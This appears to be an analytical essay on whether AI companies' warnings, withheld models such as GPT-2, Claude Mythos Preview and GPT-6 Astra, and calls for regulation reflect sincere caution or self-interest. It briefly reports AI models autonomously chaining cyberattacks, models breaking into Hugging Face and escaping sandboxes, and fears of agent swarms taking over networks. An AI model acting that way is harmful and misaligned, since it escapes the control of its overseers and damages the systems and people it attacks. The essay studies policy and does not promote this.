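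A company can benefit even from a rule it has to obey, if the rule costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They later compared it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive others out. Salop and Scheffman (1987) show that raising rivals' costs is credible, does not always require the firm to have market power already, and can work even if the rival stays in business. With Warren Schwartz, they applied the idea to regulation in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (1984).

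Suppose a law requires $50 million of tests on each new model. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1% of that revenue on testing a model, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half. If the start-up then released fewer models or charged more for them, the large company would gain even if the start-up stayed in business.

### When people believe costless talk

A warning takes little effort or money to issue, so the people who hear it have to consider what the speaker wants. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver who then takes an action that affects them both. In their model, when the two want somewhat different things, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture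 notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the messages carry no information if their interests are directly opposed.

Suppose an AI company knows how dangerous its technology is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government knows only that every level is equally likely. The government wants the strictness of its response to match the danger. The company, which would profit from regulation, wants a response that is 0.1 stricter. If the government believed exact figures, the company would overstate the danger by 0.1, so the government cannot believe them.

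The company can credibly send at most two vague messages, "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The government responds to the average danger that each message implies, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a response of 0.4, halfway between those two, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It does better by saying "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. If the company wanted a response at least 0.25 stricter than the government did, no message would convey any information about the danger.

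So a warning from a company with something to gain can still be informative, but it is imprecise. In the example, "high" could mean anything from moderate danger to the worst possible. A government would be equally wrong to ignore the warning or to assume the worst.

The same reasoning limits how much a company can deter a competitor by talking. A founder who thinks OpenAI only wants her out of the market should disregard its warnings. But their interests partly align, since a disaster at one company could lead to a ban on all of them. She should also pay more attention to warnings she can check, such as a description of a specific software flaw, and to warnings a company gives something up to support.

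### An outsider's decision to build

A warning can also change what the outsider thinks she would gain by building. Suppose she builds only if

*pV* − *K* − *L* > 0,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize, *K* is the cost of building, and *L* is the harm and legal liability that she expects to bear herself. The figures below are invented, with amounts in billions of dollars.

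| Situation | *p* | *V* | *K* | *L* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| A warning makes her expect more harm and liability | 0.2 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| The warning also convinces her that success is likelier | 0.3 | 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | +0.7 |
| A new rule then adds $1 billion to the cost | 0.3 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |

The warning deters the outsider if it only frightens her. But she also learns from it that someone has managed to build a powerful machine. In this example, a rise in her estimate of the chance of success from 20% to just 23% would cancel the deterrent, as would a 15% rise in the value of the prize. A warning alone may therefore attract builders. The rule can deter them whether or not they believe the warning, because it raises their costs.

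*L* includes only what the outsider would bear herself. A warning that AI could help to start a pandemic will hardly affect the decision of someone who doesn't care about strangers, unless a court could make her pay for the damage. Even then, a start-up cannot pay more than it owns. A conscientious outsider counts harm to others as if it were her own, so warnings discourage careful builders first and leave more of the field to reckless ones. A company that sincerely wanted to make AI safer would therefore have good reason to ask for rules as well as give warnings.

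A rule that adds $1 billion to the cost of building discourages poorly funded builders most, and may make the market more attractive to a few rich ones. If the rule kept out enough other competitors to raise the value of the prize above $11 billion, an outsider who could still afford to build would go ahead.

### Warnings that are both true and self-serving

None of these theories determines whether a warning is true. That depends on the danger, while the speaker's sincerity depends on what the speaker believes. Suppose a company warns that developers cannot reliably contain their models:

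| | The company believes its warning | The company does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Guardrails fail** | A true warning, honestly given | A true warning, dishonestly given |
| **Guardrails work** | An honest mistake | A false alarm meant to deceive |

If guardrails fail, the warning gives people accurate information even if the company issued it only to hurt its competitors. The first premise of the five-premise argument, that developers cannot contain dangerous capabilities, weakens any charge that the companies are deceiving the public about the danger. The second premise, that the developers know this, weakens the charge further because it makes the warning sincere as well. The company could then be accused only of having another reason for speaking.

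A critic who thinks the danger is mostly hype has to argue that guardrails work or that the models don't need them. The same critic cannot also cite the attack on Hugging Face as proof that nobody can contain the models.

In practice, guardrails work to some extent, and a company can be right that they fail while misleading people about how badly or why. If it blames the nature of AI for an escape that its own misconfigured sandbox made possible, it gives a false explanation for a real danger. This kind of deception is compatible with the first premise. It would also help a company that wanted to discourage others, because outsiders who believed that no sandbox could hold a frontier model would have less reason to build a better one.

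A company can also deceive people by saying too little. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that technology executives have typically played down risks, as tobacco and energy companies did. An AI company whose guardrails were failing might well profit more from silence than from a warning, especially if the public had come to treat every warning as a sales pitch.

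## Models withheld as too dangerous

A company that refuses to release a finished model loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up, so its refusal is harder to dismiss as insincere than a warning would be. A sincere company would withhold the model until it had built guardrails, or until defenders had fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. But scarcity attracts attention, so a company that wanted publicity could also withhold a model briefly and then sell it. OpenAI restricted GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

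### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent prose. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On subjects common in this text, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. It sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

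OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also kept back the training data and training code, but published a technical paper and a version of the model about a twelfth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

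In May, according to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI changed its stance and adopted what it called a staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions and study the effects of each, while selected researchers examined the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes this as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

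| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI expects that some researchers could reproduce the full model |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI thinks many groups could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI has spoken with more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Larger language models from other developers are already available |

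OpenAI reported in August that Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had followed its example by releasing models in stages. It also reported that nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size. But Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

Two master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language modelling published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, which it wasn't. They also thought publishing their model would help defenders, because large language models were the best available tool for countering text written by other models.

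When OpenAI released the full model in November, it had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no sign that they had done so, though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Its research partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. In a Cornell University survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version, so the final release added little to the risk of people believing generated text. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but the company considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

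OpenAI's leaders later disagreed about whether they had been too cautious. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the fear "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later ran OpenAI's policy research, had objected to a similar account from the company a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports him saying that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution. He worried that the company was now treating concern as alarmist unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

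Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, takes a position between the two. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) finds that every misuse OpenAI predicted happened, but mostly much later and with far better systems. He also thinks OpenAI ran too few experiments to support its claims. The digital-rights group EFF made a similar criticism in 2019, saying that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without giving evidence for them.

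This history fits sincere caution well, since OpenAI released more of the model as it learned more. The announcement may also have been advertising. OpenAI was then a fairly obscure laboratory, the announcement invited readers to apply for jobs, and Nolan reports that OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demonstration of the model it was withholding. There is less evidence that OpenAI wanted favourable rules, because it asked governments only to monitor AI's effects and progress. It was also not distracting people from present harm, because it discussed bias and fake content at length.

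Deterrence is harder to rule out. OpenAI wrote that its strategy would limit "the initial set of organizations" that might reproduce and publish its results, so it did intend to slow others down, if only for a while. Its stated reason was to give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. Clark suspects that withholding GPT-2 led more people to replicate it, because more wanted to prove the company wrong. He also estimates that the cost of training such a model fell from at most $100,000 to about $250–500 in five years, so no deterrent would have worked for long.

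Withholding GPT-2 gave defenders at least six months before anyone could download a model of that size. They used the time to study detection and propaganda, but most of the harm they were preparing for was still years away. OpenAI gained publicity but hardly any commercial lead, because others could build the same model for the price of a car.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The public first learned of Mythos when a misconfigured website exposed a draft Anthropic blog post. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it would not offer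 the model to the public.

Many of these were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's figures. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos wrote 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, wrote two in several hundred attempts. Mythos also took control of ten fully patched programs, where earlier models had caused only isolated and less serious crashes. People with no security training could ask it to look for vulnerabilities overnight.

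Anthropic's security researchers were most concerned that Mythos could exploit the flaws it found. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine these into a complete one. The paper gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries,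 according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos Preview expands to 150 orgs* (2026).

The announcement alarmed many people outside the industry. Thomas Friedman, a columnist for The New York Times, interrupted his coverage of the war with Iran to call it a "terrifying warning sign". He feared that if such a tool became widely available, any criminal or terrorist group could hack major infrastructure.

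### The case against Anthropic's claims

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Others suggested that Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, and cited the model's danger because that was a more flattering reason.

Gary Marcus made more technical objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He pointed out that the test was easier than a real attack because sandboxing, which normally confines an intruder to one part of a computer, was off. He added that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security.

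Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* collects further evidence that the ability was not new. Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considers solid progress but not a nightmarish leap. He also cites an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort in which eight existing models all detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos.

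That experiment supports the doubters less than it first appears to. A reader of Newport's essay pointed out that, according to the report by Fort's company, Aisle, the researchers gave the models the vulnerable piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Aisle describes the results as an upper bound on what the models could do unaided. Mythos had to find the flaws in much larger bodies of code, where most leads are false.

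Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of AI systems, objected that Anthropic had not published Mythos's false-positive rate, a measure of how often it reports flaws that do not exist. If a model reported 10,000 flaws and 9,000 were imaginary, its users would spend most of their time checking mistakes. Outsiders could not easily work out the rate because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could hardly publish them. Her objection also applies to small models that recognise a flaw when someone shows it to them, since they might also see flaws in sound code.

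UK AISI tested Mythos independently. According to the technology site Yaabot, the Institute's red team confirmed the model's abilities, and Mythos was the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network by itself. This result supports the claim that worried Cheng and colleagues most, that the model can chain the parts of an attack together. It does not verify Anthropic's count of thousands of flaws, and a simulation can leave out much that real intruders face, such as staff who notice them.

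AISI's result is also compatible with Marcus's view that Mythos was only incrementally better. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

A modest improvement in each step can therefore make a previously hopeless attack practical. This may also help explain how Mythos could be far ahead of Opus 4.6 at writing exploits but only moderately ahead on a benchmark. If both models took the Firefox test under the same conditions, the missing sandbox cannot explain why Mythos wrote 181 exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote two, though it does make the 181 less alarming.

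### The guarded version goes on sale

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, the version with guardrails, on general sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus takes this as proof that he had been right, and writes that Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" just as companies were beginning to limit their spending on AI. He notes that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April announcement, and that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark, all now at Anthropic, helped write the GPT-2 announcement in 2019. In his view, they have followed the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

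Anthropic says it needed time to build the guardrails. That explanation is supported by the extra staff it moved to safeguards before the launch and by Fable's later resistance to FAR.AI's attacks. Marcus's summary also leaves out that the public did not receive what Anthropic had withheld. Mythos 5, the less guarded version, went only to selected partners. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Mythos 5's successor was still available only to approved users after a new version of Fable had gone on general sale.

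This also weakens the theory that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model underneath, so if Anthropic had enough capacity to sell one of them to everybody, a shortage cannot explain why it restricted the other. A shortage might still have contributed to the decision in April.

Anthropic could have believed that Mythos was dangerous without guardrails and also enjoyed the publicity from withholding it. The order of events fits both motives, since the company may have needed nine weeks to build guardrails or may have used that time to create suspense. But a company interested only in suspense would have had little reason to build guardrails strict enough to annoy paying customers.

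A weaker version of the claim that Anthropic wanted favourable rules is still plausible. Marcus mentions private meetings in Washington, and a company that briefs officials about a danger may hope to influence their response. If that was the plan, it went badly, because the government suspended Fable three days after its launch. The warning is less likely to have been a distraction, since it drew attention to harm that Anthropic's own product might cause almost immediately.

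Strategic deterrence is also a poor explanation for withholding the model. Anthropic predicted that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, which would encourage competitors more than deter them. It also gave early access to Google, which makes a rival model, though OpenAI was not among the launch partners. Glasswing did not prevent small AI companies from building their own models, though they might reasonably complain that it favoured large firms.

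The delay gave defenders some extra time, but some got much more than others. The first partners had nine weeks with Mythos before Fable's release, and the 150 organisations that joined in June had one week. Both groups kept an advantage after the release, because Fable's guardrails were supposed to stop other users from finding and exploiting flaws in the same way.

Even nine weeks is a short time to repair the world's software. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that much real damage comes from flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. When a company publishes a patch, attackers can study it to work out what was wrong, then attack anyone who has not installed it. A head start therefore has to give companies time to write patches and users time to install them. If Glasswing's partners publish thousands of patches, users who are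 slow to install them could be in more danger for a while than if nobody had found the flaws.

Anthropic also gained time to work on its guardrails while some of the world's largest companies learned to use its model. Some of those companies may pay to keep using it once their credits run out.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted Astra less than Anthropic had restricted Mythos. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its safety policy's highest level, in hacking. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. A limited group of organisations got access first, and OpenAI said paying ChatGPT subscribers would get it within days.

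The strongest cyber abilities went only to a small group of testers, while vetted defenders could apply for the intermediate access of Daybreak Blue.

OpenAI had thus restricted Astra for much the same reason that Anthropic restricted Mythos, less than five months after Mythos was announced. Altman's charge of fear-based marketing would apply to his own company too, unless he could explain why only Astra's dangers were real. He had also dismissed the worry about GPT-2 that April, but that is consistent with restricting Astra, which can break into computers, whereas GPT-2 could barely keep to a subject.

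OpenAI's conduct fits sincere caution, because it restricted the abilities it rated most dangerous, but it fits advertising at least as well. Calling Astra too good at hacking for ordinary customers tells them it is powerful, and OpenAI could immediately sell them nearly everything else the model does. Withholding a few abilities also gives up much less revenue than withholding a whole model, so it is weaker evidence that the company believes its warning.

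Distraction would have been an odd motive, because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that July and the company had good reason to draw attention away from hacking. The restriction also works poorly as a deterrent, since it limits what customers can do with Astra but leaves competitors free to build an equivalent. It could still help OpenAI obtain favourable rules by presenting it as a company that can be trusted to decide who should have dangerous tools.

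Astra's release affects defenders differently from a delay. Among defenders, only vetted users have a head start for as long as the restriction lasts, provided that attackers cannot get past the guardrails or find an equally capable model elsewhere. OpenAI gained little extra time by restricting these abilities, but it didn't need much because it could start earning money from the rest of the model immediately.

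## Calls for regulation and a slower pace

A company that withholds a model restrains only itself, but a law can also restrain its competitors. Critics who suspect the leading companies of wanting to shut out competitors therefore look closely at the rules those companies ask for. Stigler's and Yandle's work suggests checking which developers the rules would bind and whether the companies also lobby for them.

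### The appeals of 2023

Altman made the best-known early request for regulation on 16 May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license developers working above a certain level of capability and revoke the licence of any that broke its safety standards. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international body, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. The body could inspect the largest AI projects, require audits and restrict how developers used their models. OpenAI also suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year.

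OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits, but it did not say where the threshold should be. The exemption would probably have covered a firm that built a simple medical chatbot, but a firm that wanted to overtake OpenAI would have had to cross the threshold. Such an exemption protects most small developers but not the few that might become direct rivals, which strategic deterrence would target.

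On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it, as did many academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The statement didn't propose any particular law, so it could help the leading companies only indirectly, by making lawmakers more receptive to requests like Altman's. The academics' signatures show that people with no frontier model to sell shared the fear, but they don't show why the executives signed.

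### From transparency to a speed limit

Anthropic's requests were at first more modest. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the company worried early laws would impose pointless duties and miss the most important risks. It therefore supported laws that required developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He says Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

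Because of Claude Mythos, he concluded that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. He wanted outside experts to test each model for dangers in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wanted the government to be able to block any model that failed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress, for two reasons. First, companies were increasingly using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought this could outpace their ability to control the results. Second, after the attack on Hugging Face, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

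Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek a wider agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to slow down,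 saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's government was also dismissive.

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei says it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Because the accord is voluntary, it cannot shut out newcomers, but no one can enforce it against the companies that signed either. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

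### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei's second essay turned his plan into an outline for a law. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the five principles in detail:

1. A developer would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block their release, training or internal use.
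3. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in some banks.
4. A developer would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safeguards that each requires. It could stop a model that lacked them even if the model posed no imminent danger.

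Amodei compares the fourth principle to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. It is meant to give people time to study a new model before that model helps build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the company's wait lasts only 14 days.

*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI memo by Altman and Brockman, is shorter and less specific. It proposes a limit on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, which society could raise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called this a high-level idea and admitted it was "not a natural position for me", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI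 Superintelligence Control Question*.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-twenty chance has a perplexity of 20. If that chance rises to one in ten, its perplexity falls to 10. The score depends on the text and on how the model divides it into pieces, so a regulator would have to standardise both. A low perplexity doesn't directly show whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

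Perplexity is also an awkward basis for a limit defined relative to people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models beat people at predicting the next token, which perplexity measures. Perplexity therefore cannot by itself show how much smarter than people a model is, which may be why OpenAI would use other tests too.

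### Fixed costs and size thresholds

The regulatory capture argument starts from the fact that a safety test costs about the same whoever pays for it. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks's reply to Amodei: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Freedom Bunker's admiring account of his campaign.

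Vice President JD Vance expressed the same suspicion at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether that regulation would be "for the benefit of the incumbent". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil. He argues that regulation for laboratories with many lawyers lets those laboratories write the rules and shut everyone else out.

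Amodei replies that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Existing laws and Anthropic's June proposal partly support his claim. They measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train it.

| Law or proposal | Computing threshold | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties |
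| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue |
| EU AI Act, rules on "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Anthropic's framework of June 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

A start-up with $20 million in revenue would be exempt from New York's law and most of California's, however large its model. It would also be exempt from Anthropic's framework unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to the figures in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Illinois' SB 315 is also a transparency law and does not require a licence.

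Critics answer that a threshold can catch more companies over time. In October 2026 Sacks attacked a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. The bill treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models and would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He put the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

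A rough calculation shows why he is concerned. Suppose a company rents AI chips at $2 an hour and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. A run of 10^27 operations would cost $1.4 billion. If computing prices halved every two years, the smaller run would cost less than $2 million after six years.

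Sacks's objection therefore depends largely on whether the October bill also had a financial threshold. If it had one like that in Anthropic's June framework, a small company could train a model above 10^25 FLOP without being covered. Otherwise, many start-ups might eventually have to follow rules justified by the danger of much larger models. In the June framework, Anthropic also proposed reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and gradually basing them on capability instead of computing power. That could correct a threshold that had become too low, but Anthropic's stated reason was that dangerous models would need less computing power, which might justify covering smaller models.

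Sacks also worries about businesses that adapt existing models. He argues that a large laboratory can spread the cost of testing over one family of models, while many companies use small models tailored to a single job. Whether these businesses must comply depends on how a law treats modified models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that adapts a model as its new provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training computation. California's law includes both the original computation and that used for later changes, so a start-up that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might count as a frontier developer, though without the duties reserved for companies with high revenue.

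Even an exempt start-up could lose out if a law stopped the developer of an open-weight model from releasing it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls open models possibly the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. But safety advocates point out that people can download smaller models and customise them until few guardrails remain. Regulating such models would close this safety gap but strengthen the charge of regulatory capture, which an exemption would answer.

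### Who would write and run the tests

A company can also benefit from a rule by deciding what counts as compliance. In the summer of 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

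Sacks called the "self-regulatory" part "a total fig leaf". He thought the body would really be a government agency that approved models before release, a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He also predicted that it would become "pure regulatory capture". A slow agency can still favour large firms, but delays would most hurt companies that release frontier models often, which are mainly the large ones.

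The American Conservative is more concerned about the evaluators. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that METR gets some of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the foundation, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has also hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset Anthropic, though the auditors of public companies face the same problem.

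Amodei's proposals would let the government supply evaluators or license private ones. That would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator, but the government would still need people who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for or with the companies. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, points out that some of the blueprint's obligations depend on prerequisites the blueprint does not mention. If Congress passed the rules before the government had its own tests and staff, the agency would probably have to rely on the companies' tests and staff.

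OpenAI's memo raises the same suspicion, since it proposes a measure that OpenAI already uses to track its own progress. But monitorability would be the main test for passing the first threshold, and OpenAI has admitted that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its earlier models. If OpenAI had wanted a test that favoured itself, it could have chosen one on which it performed better.

Le Pogam objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI, but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Amodei did ask in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The concern had a concrete basis, because the government had suspended Claude Fable 5 that month without giving specific reasons in writing. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of "presidential regulation"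 less transparent, accountable and stable than rules set out in law.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

A court could treat an agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to train weaker models or release them later much like an agreement among car makers to build fewer cars, which would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output. Amodei concedes in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

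Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that arguments for exempting an industry from competition should be made to Congress. AI companies could still share safety research or agree on common tests with less legal risk. By early November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was offering them legal advice.

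The law is much more permissive about lobbying. In the 1950s a group of railways paid for a publicity campaign to turn lawmakers and the public against lorry companies. The Supreme Court ruled in *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act did not forbid such a campaign, even if its purpose was to destroy competition. An AI company therefore runs less legal risk by asking Congress to slow the whole industry than by making a private agreement with its rivals. The risk is lower whether the company is frightened or greedy, so a preference for legislation is weak evidence of its motives.

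The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that laws take time, so companies should also "voluntarily work together to set standards". Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a cautious developer does not fall behind a careless one. They cite OpenAI's September pause, which they say put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Critics are right that such standards could also suit leading developers who want to spend less on overtaking each other.

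Whether a speed limit would protect the leader depends on which models it covers. Suppose a new model would make AI research a third faster. During a 90-day wait, its developer would do research that would have taken 67.5 days with the new model, and so lose about 22 days. If the rule applied only to models significantly more capable than any existing one, a follower could avoid the wait and catch up by about 22 days. If it applied to every model above a fixed line, the follower would also have to wait and would stay behind.

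The leading developer could also sell its new model during the wait, as long as nobody used it to build a better one, so it could keep earning money while its research slowed. On the same assumptions, Anthropic loses three or four days per model under its 14-day rule.

### Critics who want stronger limits

Some critics accept that the danger is real but think the companies have asked for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build such AI first.

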